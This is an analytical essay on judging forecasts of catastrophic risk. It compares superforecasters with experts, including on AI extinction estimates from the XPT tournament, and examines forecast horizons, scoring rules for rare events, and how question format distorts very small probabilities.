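Unlike the scientists in these studies, many experts on catastrophic risks chose their field because they were already worried. Suppose that among 1,000 biology graduates, 900 think there is a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic killing a tenth of humanity, and 100 think the chance is 10%. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second go to work on preventing it, the field gains 9 people who say 1% and 10 who say 10%. A survey of these specialists would find a median of 10%, ten times the median among the graduates, even though the specialists have learned nothing new about the risk.

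The specialists may still be right, since the worried graduates may have noticed something real. Years of study could also have changed their minds in either direction. But when people enter a field because they already hold an opinion, their agreement on it is weaker evidence than the same agreement in a field people enter for other reasons. Career incentives can also lower risk estimates. Researchers who build a technology have reasons to play down its dangers, and IFP notes that departments that fund science may have to present the projects they have backed favorably.

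Generalists tend to underestimate a risk when a technical warning about it is correct. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 3% if a certain argument about loss of control is sound, and 0.1% if it isn't. A forecaster who can't follow the technical details, and who has seen many alarming arguments fail, might give the argument a 10% chance of being sound. Her estimate is then 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.39%, close to the superforecasters' median in the XPT. An expert who is sure the argument is sound would estimate 3%, the AI experts' median. He may be sure because he can check the argument or because he already believed it when he entered the field, and the gap between the two medians would be the same in either case.

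Generalists should therefore do best on questions that resolve soon, draw on public information and have plenty of past cases, especially when the specialists have a stake in the answer. Whether a particular clinical trial will succeed is a good example. Specialists should do best when they have private information, or when the answer depends on a mechanism that few outsiders understand. They may also keep an advantage on some slow-moving subjects, as nuclear-proliferation experts did over 25 years. Forecasting extinction from AI depends heavily on understanding the mechanism, and there are no past cases, which favours specialists, but it also requires skill with small probabilities and detachment from the field's own worries. No study has shown that either group has all three. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the XPT's resolved short-run questions, so the superforecasters'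 victories over specialists elsewhere are not enough reason to side with them against the experts.

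## How accuracy changes as the forecast horizon lengthens

The XPT questions scored so far resolved within three years, but the estimates that superforecasters and experts disagree about extend to 2100. The argument from the track record therefore also depends on its second premise, that forecasting skill persists over much longer horizons. Accuracy almost certainly falls as the horizon lengthens. The important questions are how fast it falls and whether good forecasters remain more accurate than others.

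### From one year to five

Tetlock's 2005 study mostly covered events one, three or five years away. Both specialists and outsiders became less accurate at longer horizons, at rates that varied with region, period and subject. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner say that accuracy declined towards chance five years out. They see no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

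In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) checked the scores behind this claim and found a smaller drop than he had assumed. The scores compared forecasts for one or two years ahead with forecasts mostly for three to five years ahead, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues agree in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024) that the study contained no direct evidence about longer horizons.

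Muehlhauser reproduces a curve from the Good Judgment Project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA that plots forecasters' discrimination against the time left before a question closed. Discrimination is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser says this is at least compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer horizons, but he doesn't claim more because most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

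### Easy questions with distant deadlines

Superforecasters may have been less accurate at 375 days than at 125, even though the curve is flat between them. A forecast made 375 days before closing can only come from a question that ran for at least that long, so the two points come from different sets of questions. If the long-running questions were easier, that could have hidden a loss of accuracy with distance on every question.

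Suppose a forecasting site has equal numbers of two kinds of question. The first kind is about close elections and opens two months before the vote. Forecasters average a Brier score of 0.20 on these at the start and 0.15 in the last week. (Brier scores in this section use the 0-to-1 scale.) The second kind asks whether a stable government will survive for three years, and forecasters average 0.06 at the start and 0.03 with two months to go. On both kinds, forecasts are less accurate further ahead. But pooling the forecasts gives an average score of 0.06 at three years and 0.115 at two months, so a reader might conclude that people predict the distant future more accurately than the near future. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

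Real data can mislead in the same way. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, analyses about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a less formal site where any user can settle a question. The Metaculus forecasts are crowd medians recorded over time, and the PredictionBook ones are individual forecasts. In the pooled data, how far ahead a forecast was made had almost no correlation with its Brier score. The correlation was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where more distant forecasts were therefore very slightly better. Questions that ran longer also got slightly better scores on PredictionBook, with a correlation of −0.05, but there was no detectable relation on Metaculus.

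On both Metaculus and PredictionBook, forecasts on the same question were less accurate the further they were made from its resolution, as expected. Each extra month added roughly 0.09 to the Brier score on Metaculus and 0.07 on PredictionBook, after niplav dropped PredictionBook questions with fewer than ten forecasts. These rates can't hold for long, because at 0.09 a month the score would pass 1, the worst possible, within about a year.

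niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook, while another gave 75 days and less than a day. When the answer depends this much on the choice of curve, the data can't settle it. Half the forecasts on each site looked less than about four months ahead, and fewer than a quarter looked more than a year ahead.

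Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids Simpson's paradox, but accuracy then improves near the deadline partly because there is less time left for anything to happen. Suppose a prime minister has a 3% chance of losing office in any month, and a question asks whether she will lose it within a year. The right forecast is 31% at the start and, if she is still in office, 3% with a month to go. A forecaster who gives exactly these numbers can expect a Brier score of 0.21 at the start and 0.03 in the final month, although he has learned nothing new about how secure she is.

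### Why old forecasts are hard to score

To test ten-year forecasts, researchers must either wait ten years or find old ones. Muehlhauser tried old forecasts and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", a phrase that could cover chess programs or exclude every machine that existed in 2000. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available to check it gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

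Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had been 50% or 90% sure. Their forecasts could rarely be compared with a simple method, such as extending a trend, so a forecaster could look accurate by predicting only the obvious. Few exercises included a plan to check the results, which left participants little reason to try hard, and hardly any were designed to show which methods worked. Muehlhauser also questioned how far results from other people's questions would apply to his employer's forecasts about its grants. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, choosing researchers whose earlier work he considered unusually transparent. The study had many of the same problems, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

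The XPT avoided several of these faults, but its forecasts for 2100 will still be impossible to score for decades.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock had, however, asked some people for longer forecasts as a sideline to his earlier research, and he and his colleagues scored these in the 2024 paper. Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, each covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change, through secession or a shift between neighbouring states.

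The researchers counted participants as specialists in a topic if it was central to their professional work. By this rule, there were 4 specialists in nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with 9 specialists in borders. The other participants were well-educated generalists or specialists in other topics.

Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where change is slow and its causes fairly well known, because they wanted to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They excluded hopeless questions, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years, and very easy ones, such as whether Iceland will build a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. Since the 1997 group answered some of the same questions as the 1988 group, these three countries account for 5 changes in 42 questions. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases. The average Brier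 scores were:

| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Others | Always give the base rate | Always say "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
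| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base-rate column is hard to beat because it uses the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance. Across all three horizons, proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

As the forecast horizon lengthened, error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. More borders changed over longer periods, which would increase error by itself, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the error score for base-rate forecasts rose by 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years. At 25 years, people forecasting borders were only slightly more accurate than the base rate, while proliferation specialists still had half the base rate's error.

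The proliferation specialists did better mostly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would become declared nuclear powers from those that wouldn't. For the 25-year period, they gave an average of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists exaggerated the danger of proliferation less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger that made their field important.

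Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists also did better when the comparison included only the three countries that actually tested weapons, and when it added other hard cases such as Iran, Iraq and Libya. They cite these results in response to the possible objection that anyone who read a good newspaper in 1997 knew to worry about Pakistan and not about Sweden. The specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger if Iran had built a bomb between 2008 and 2022.

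These results give the second premise some support. The proliferation specialists were slightly ahead at five years, and they lost accuracy more slowly than the others afterwards. If that pattern is general, superforecasters' lead at 300 days is a reason to expect some lead at 25 years. But the specialists were probably ahead because they knew their subject. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. The forecasts suggest that this view was common among specialists but not among outsiders. A superforecaster without that knowledge might have done no better than the other generalists.

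Nobody knows how superforecasters' accuracy changes over long horizons, because none took part in the study by Tetlock and colleagues. Superforecasters were first selected more than a decade after its second round of forecasts. The evidence about specialists is also thin. All the successes in predicting proliferation depend on three countries, and the main statistical test treats 126 scores as separate evidence although they come from 42 questions at three horizons. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of their answers were 0%. Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", and their results can't show how well anyone would predict faster or less familiar changes.

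They also extend the trends beyond 25 years by fitting curves to the scores. On these curves, border forecasts become as bad as saying 50% every time at just over 50 years, while proliferation specialists still comfortably beat that standard at 100 years. This standard is very low for uncommon events. Answering "no change" to every proliferation question would also have beaten it easily, with a score of 0.12 at 25 years. The curves also depend on accuracy continuing to decline as it did between 5 and 25 years, which is in doubt.

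### How small risks add up

A longer horizon also raises the probability itself, because a danger that persists has more chances to strike. If the risk is the same in every period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event is:

risk over the whole time = 1 − (1 − risk per period)^(number of periods)

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%, because the chance of avoiding war for all 100 years is 0.99 to the 100th power, or 36.6%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people usually underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

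On proliferation and borders, estimates from the study's own forecasters rose by an average of 4 percentage points between the 5- and 10-year horizons and by another 8 points between 10 and 25 years, so participants were not just repeating their first answer. The compounding formula differed from their later answers by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for simple addition. For instance, someone who gave 20%, 50% and 80% for the three periods should have given 20%, 36% and 67% according to the formula.

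However, most people whose first estimate was 10% or more ended up below what the formula implied. They may have stayed too close to that estimate, as people often do, or they may have expected the risk to fall, in which case the formula doesn't apply. Tetlock and colleagues prefer the first explanation for this period, partly because the proliferation specialists, who were more accurate, also came closest to the formula.

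Applied to the XPT, the formula converts a 1% chance of extinction over the 78 years to 2100 into a constant risk of about 1 in 7,800 a year, and a 6% chance into about 1 in 1,300. On a one-year question, forecasters with either view would give a number very close to zero and almost certainly be right, so their short-term records would reveal little about which long-range forecast is better. The risk from a new technology is also unlikely to be constant, so a long-range forecaster has to judge how it will change as well as how large it is now.

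### A century of nuclear war forecasts

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table gives the average answers and the values the compounding formula produces from each group's 10-year average.

| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Implied by their 10-year figure | Others | Implied by their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
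| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages look consistent across the two horizons. Much of the others' apparent failure to compound could come from averaging people with very different views, since they disagreed widely about the 10-year risk. Suppose half of a group says 0% for ten years and the other half says 26%, for an average of 13%. If everyone compounds correctly, the first half still says 0% for a century and the second half says 95%. Their average is then 48%, close to the others' actual 42%.

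The two groups gave very different answers for 10 years but nearly the same answer for 100. Tetlock and colleagues had hoped that the views of forecasters with better records on nearer questions would help narrow the uncertainty about the distant future. Those views can help settle a dispute about the long run only if they differ from everyone else's, and at 100 years they barely did.

Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and this correlation rose from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. Forecasters may have had less specific evidence at longer horizons and relied more on their broader beliefs. The coarse answer scale could also have produced some of the increase, since people who differed about a small 10-year risk often had to give the same answer.

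No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, got better scores. Their average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. One war would have reversed the ranking. If it had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. If it had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37. The specialists would have fallen further behind under the logarithmic score. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the reversal follows logically, since whoever gave an event the lower probability must score worse if it happens.

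The specialists' better score is therefore very weak evidence that they understood the risk of nuclear war. Like survival in the XPT, 25 years without a nuclear war was likely on either view (89% on the specialists' and 82% on the other), so it favours the specialists by a ratio of only about 1.09 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the true risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for all 25 years.

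## Calibration and discrimination on rare events

Twenty-five years without a nuclear war couldn't show which of two low estimates of its risk was more accurate. The third premise of the argument from the record, that forecasting skill extends to rare events, relies on hundreds of scored questions being more informative. But errors in very small probabilities barely change the usual accuracy scores, and detecting them takes a great many questions about rare events.

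### What a wrong zero costs

Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about unlikely events, and one of the events happens. The first forecaster always says 0%. She scores 0 on 99 questions and 1 on the other, for an average Brier score of 0.0100. (Brier scores in this section again use the 0-to-1 scale.) The second always says 1%, which matches the frequency. He scores 0.0001 on 99 questions and 0.9801 on the other, for an average of 0.0099. Her total penalty is 0.01 larger than his, about the same as the difference between saying 50% and 51% on a single event that happens. Even if every event really has a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case she scores better.

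A wrong probability worsens a forecaster's Brier score, on average, by the square of the error. If the right probability is 3%, a forecast of 0.38% adds 0.0262², or about 0.0007, to the score on that question. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, report an average Brier score of 0.093 for superforecasters on the Good Judgment Project's yes/no questions, so this error would raise that average by less than 1%. Researchers who select people by Brier score will therefore hardly notice if someone habitually rounds small probabilities to zero.

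The Brier score can reward a forecast of zero for a rare event. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, imagines an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says 0 and another says 1 in 400. The first gets the better expected Brier score, even though the first has called a possible event impossible and the second is off by a factor of only 2.5. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the general rule that, for any event with a chance below 50%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

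Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. His example doesn't justify going that far, because a forecaster who gave the true probability, 1 in 1,000, would still expect the best score. But all forecasters in a real tournament are somewhat wrong, and on rare events the Brier score penalizes them less for erring towards zero than for erring upwards.

The logarithmic score doesn't favour zero in this way. In the set of 100 questions, the forecaster who says 1% averages 0.056, while the one who says 0% gets the infinite penalty for a wrong zero. But a few observations can dominate the comparison, as Serafini and colleagues note. Researchers also have to alter forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% before they can use the score. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which looks for signs of skill in forecasters' written explanations, mentions that such forecasts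 are not uncommon. They made up 19% of the data used by Friedman and colleagues, who changed them to 1% and 99%. This change removes the penalty for rounding 1% down to 0%, because both forecasts then get the same score.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose one forecaster says 1% to every question in a long series and another says 0.1%. Each event that happens favours the first by 10 to 1, because he gave it ten times the probability. Each event that doesn't happen favours the second, but only by 0.999/0.99, or 1.009 to 1. If the questions are independent, multiplying these ratios gives the total strength of the evidence. In logarithms, the average contribution of each question is:

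evidence per question = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Here *p* is the right probability and *q* is the wrong one. If 1% is right and 0.1% is wrong, each question contributes 0.0141 on average. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so it takes about 213 questions on average to favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1. If 0.1% is right, each question contributes less, and it takes about 445 to favour the 0.1% forecaster by the same ratio.

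Luck can still make the wrong forecaster look better. If 213 questions each have a true chance of 1%, there is a 12% chance that none of the events happens, and the evidence then favours the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. The XPT medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, are larger and slightly closer together in ratio. Separating forecasters who gave those probabilities for every question in a series would take about 83 questions if 3% is right and 160 if 0.38% is right.

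A tournament could ask that many questions, but it would be hard to make them independent. If it asked whether each of 200 airlines will go bankrupt this year, for example, one fuel crisis could settle dozens of the questions.

Seismologists come closest to having enough cases because they divide a map into thousands of cells and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often scores from 10,000 independent cells would distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.033%. When the true probability was 0.1%, the Brier score could not clearly distinguish the forecasts 79% of the time, and the logarithmic score could not 70% of the time. About 6,900 cells would be enough on average by the 20-to-1 standard, but Serafini and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the confidence interval for the difference in scores to exclude zero.

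### Alarms that are nearly always false

Forecasters with poor calibration on small probabilities might still have good discrimination. To measure discrimination, researchers pick a threshold and treat every forecast above it as an alarm. The hit rate is the share of events that had an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that had one. Lowering the threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and guessing produces a diagonal line. The area under the curve measures discrimination, and Muehlhauser reproduced this measure for different horizons.

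Tetlock and colleagues used approximate curves of this kind to estimate that, at a 50% hit rate, superforecasters have a false-alarm rate of 16% and ordinary forecasters 31%. To catch 84% of events, superforecasters would have to accept a false-alarm rate of 50%, and ordinary forecasters 67%.

The curve doesn't show how many alarms are right, because this also depends on how common the event is. Take 100,000 cases with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. There are 100 events, and the superforecaster catches 50 of them. She also raises an alarm on 16% of the 99,900 non-events, which is 15,984 false alarms. Only 50 of her 16,034 alarms are right, or about 0.3%. At the same point on each curve, the share of correct alarms changes with the base rate as follows:

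| Base rate | Superforecasters' alarms that are right | Ordinary forecasters' alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 41% |
| 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.31% | 0.16% |

Superforecasters keep their advantage at every base rate, and for very rare events their alarms are right about twice as often. But an alarm from one of them only raises a 0.1% risk to 0.31%. If a superforecaster raises her alarm threshold until she catches only 10% of events, and her ROC curve keeps the same shape, her false-alarm rate falls to about 1.1%, but still fewer than 1% of her alarms are right. People may reasonably act on such an alarm if the danger is bad enough, even though it will almost never turn out to be correct.

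The table also assumes that a curve from questions in the 10% to 90% range applies to events a hundred times rarer. In their reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb's attack on the tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They add that neither side knows how rare events must be before the gains disappear.

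### How often do unlikely events happen?

The direct test of low forecasts is to collect all the events that people gave, say, a 0% to 5% chance and count how many happened. The number of questions limits what this can show. If none of 100 independent events happens, their true frequency could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate none would happen in about one such set in twenty.

The number of questions limits what a study can show about calibration on rare events, because all the forecasts on a question are scored against the same outcome. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) reported that its better forecasters were well calibrated, "especially for low probabilities", but it covered only the first 48 questions to resolve. If all 48 had been about remote events and none had happened, the true frequency could still have been 6%. Friedman and colleagues had far more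 data, 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people, but these came from 380 questions. Even 380 remote events with no occurrences would be compatible with a true frequency of 0.8%, twice the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI.

Most of those 380 questions were not about remote events, and forecasters often gave low numbers because little time remained before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues classed 109,240 forecasts as easy because they were at most 5% or at least 95% and were made within two weeks of the closing date. A forecaster who puts the chance of a president losing office in the next two days at 1% may be well calibrated, but she has had little practice at judging whether a danger is remote over decades.

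The evidence is also mixed on whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate unlikely outcomes. Metaculus users gave likely events too high a probability. A 95% forecast that something will happen is also a 5% forecast that it won't, so these users underestimated some unlikely outcomes. Metaculus suggests that people overlook the many ways a likely event can fail to happen, while an unlikely event can usually come about in only a few ways. If this is correct, people would also overestimate humanity's chance of surviving to 2100. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers made a similar mistake with their early forecasts of 100%.

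Betting markets usually err the other way. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) describes the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes win less often than their prices imply, and cites a study that found it in 300,000 contracts on the prediction exchange Kalshi. Some baseball and ice hockey markets show the reverse. Traders may pay high prices for unlikely outcomes because they misjudge the chances, but *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) lists other possible causes, including a taste for risk, unequal information and the way the market works.

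Combining markets on different subjects can also make them look better calibrated than they are. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), a single calibration curve can hide differences between subjects and between horizons. Suppose events priced at 2% happen 4% of the time in politics and never in sport. With equal numbers of each, the combined curve looks perfect at 2%, even though the prices are wrong for both subjects. A good overall curve therefore can't show whether a 2% forecast is accurate on a new subject such as extinction.

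### The precision of forecasters' numbers

The fourth premise was that people's tiny numbers express real judgments. Friedman and colleagues tested how much information was in the exact numbers by making them less exact. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The median increases in error were:

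| Number of categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters lost much more accuracy from rounding than other forecasters did because their original forecasts were more accurate. Friedman and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of categories at which rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. For the average superforecaster, that number was 11.3, so each category was about nine percentage points wide. Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would fall into the same category.

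Superforecasters may still be able to tell those two probabilities apart. Detecting a smaller loss of accuracy takes more forecasts, as Friedman and colleagues point out, so the number of categories partly reflects the amount of data. Equal-width categories also suit the middle of the scale better than the ends. Rounding raised superforecasters' average error by 86% in the lowest of seven categories, which runs from 0% to 14%, compared with 2% in the middle category, so the exact values of their low forecasts clearly contained information.

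The 86% result is less impressive than it looks. If an event doesn't happen, changing a forecast from 1% to the midpoint of about 7% raises the Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.005, which is a fifty-fold increase but less than a hundredth of a point. The result shows that superforecasters were right to go well below 7% on many questions, but not whether they were right to say 0.1% instead of 1%, because almost any low number beats 7% when the event doesn't happen.

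Forecasters as a whole did worse near zero. Many had been too sure that something wouldn't happen. Under the logarithmic score, replacing their forecasts in the lowest category with 7% reduced the median error by 7.5%, even though the researchers had already changed every 0% to 1%. The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise well for superforecasters' distinctions of several percentage points, but doesn't support it for distinctions below 1%.

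### Better scores and larger pools

Meteorologists have long had to judge forecasts of rare events, and they have developed measures for the purpose. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, used 6,266 rainfall readings from Eskdalemuir in Scotland to show what goes wrong with ordinary ones. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero, whatever skill the forecasts had. They proposed an index that compares how fast the two rates fall:

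extremal dependence index = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

*H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Guessing scores 0 and the best possible score is 1. A forecaster with a 50% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate scores 0.45, as does one who catches only 10% of some much rarer events but has a false-alarm rate of 0.23%. The index can therefore reveal skill on rare events that a falling hit rate would conceal. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a symmetric version of it for testing forecasters on extreme risks. In meteorology, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) ask in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* whether it can also be used for events that are not rare.

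The index has two weaknesses for the dispute about extinction. It needs yes/no forecasts, so it measures how well someone separates events from non-events and ignores the size of the probabilities. If a forecaster multiplied all her small probabilities by ten and raised the threshold for a "yes" to match, her score wouldn't change. The index also can't be calculated until a forecaster has correctly predicted at least one event, because the logarithm of a zero hit rate is infinite.

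Some scores designed for rare events make evaluation less reliable. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a betting score, in which forecasts win or lose against each other. Serafini and colleagues show that this score can reward forecasts that are too low. In one example, they compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% separately with a reference forecast of 0.5%. Although 0.1% was correct, the score favoured 0.033% a third of the time and almost never favoured 0.1%.

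A simpler remedy is to ask many more questions about unlikely events and pool the results. A thousand independent questions with a true chance of about 1% would produce around ten events, enough to expose a forecaster who had said 0.1% to all of them. This would be a real improvement on the existing tournaments, because it would test the third premise directly on ordinary rare events. (The way a question asks for a tiny probability can also change the answer, so the wording would have to be consistent.)

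Good calibration across a pool of events doesn't show that each forecast is accurate. Suppose half of the thousand events have a 0.1% chance and the other half a 1.9% chance. A forecaster who gives every event a 1% chance will look perfectly calibrated, even though every forecast is wrong. A pool of bankruptcies, resignations and earthquakes would also contain nothing like an unprecedented technology, so a forecaster could do well on it and still misjudge AI. To use these results for AI, researchers would have to assume that the skill transfers, which is the point in dispute.

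### Forecasts that nobody can collect on

Asking more questions can't make an extinction forecast scorable. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100. Someone who thinks the chance is 6% has no reason to buy it even at one cent, because he loses the cent if humanity survives and can't collect the dollar if it doesn't. Sellers never have to pay out, so the price should fall towards zero whatever traders believe about the risk.

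Scoring rules fail for the same reason. The Brier score rewards honesty only if someone records the outcome whether or not the event happens. Only survivors can score an extinction forecast, so a forecast of *q* can only receive a score of *q*². Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 6% still does best by forecasting 0%. The logarithmic score fails too, because nobody would be left to apply its heavy penalty for a wrong forecast of 0%.

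If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the survivors can check the forecasts. The XPT's medians of 9% and 20% are far enough from zero for the outcome to provide some evidence about their accuracy, though it would be only a single observation. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, so organisers have to reward something other than accuracy. The XPT's prizes for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts gave people a reason to take the question seriously, but a forecaster could win them by understanding what the others believed, whether or not those beliefs were accurate.

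## How the question format changes very small probabilities

One way to test the fourth premise, that people's very small probabilities express real judgments, is to ask the same people the same question in two forms. When the institute behind the XPT did this with members of the public, their median answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### The public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as percentages, the probabilities of several risks from the XPT. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

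The institute then recontacted people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median answer | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
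|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The examples contain no information about extinction, so respondents had no new reason to think it less likely. For comparison, the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts gave estimates of extinction from AI that differ by only a factor of eight.

The ratio between the two answers changed much less than the answers themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. People may therefore have had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the risk but almost no idea what probability to assign to it.

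The second set of answers isn't clearly more accurate than the first, because its estimate of 1 in 15 million is hard to defend. It implies that human extinction is 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it, so the estimate has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed.

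Suppose someone has an argument that the risk is 1 in 15 million. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, she puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, as in the earlier example of a technical warning about AI, gives an overall estimate of about 1 in 940,000, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of error. To arrive at an overall estimate of 1 in 15 million, she would need to be much surer of her reasoning than anyone can be about technology in 2100, though this doesn't show that 5% is right.

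### What the survey leaves open

The institute changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples at once. To separate their effects, researchers would need four groups, with each format tested with and without examples. Either change could plausibly have had a large effect. People mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections, so asking for odds may itself suggest that the event is unlikely.

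There is some evidence that the examples affected respondents' answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further survey that left out the lowest examples. Several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

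The respondents were also neither superforecasters nor specialists. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the format affected the XPT's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on either group.

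The guess is reasonable, and the XPT data give it some support. Participants used very small numbers without examples to prompt them. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI, excluding answers of zero, was about 1.2 in 100 million a year, or roughly 1 in a million by 2100.

Even if superforecasters are "less affected" by the format, the effect could still be large. If the second format reduced their 0.38% by a factor of ten, it would become 1 in 2,600, a larger factor than the one between their estimate and the AI experts'. Professionals can also be influenced by the scale. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who marked probabilities concerning cancer of the oesophagus on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with having so few reference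 points, and they seemed to space their marks partly for looks.

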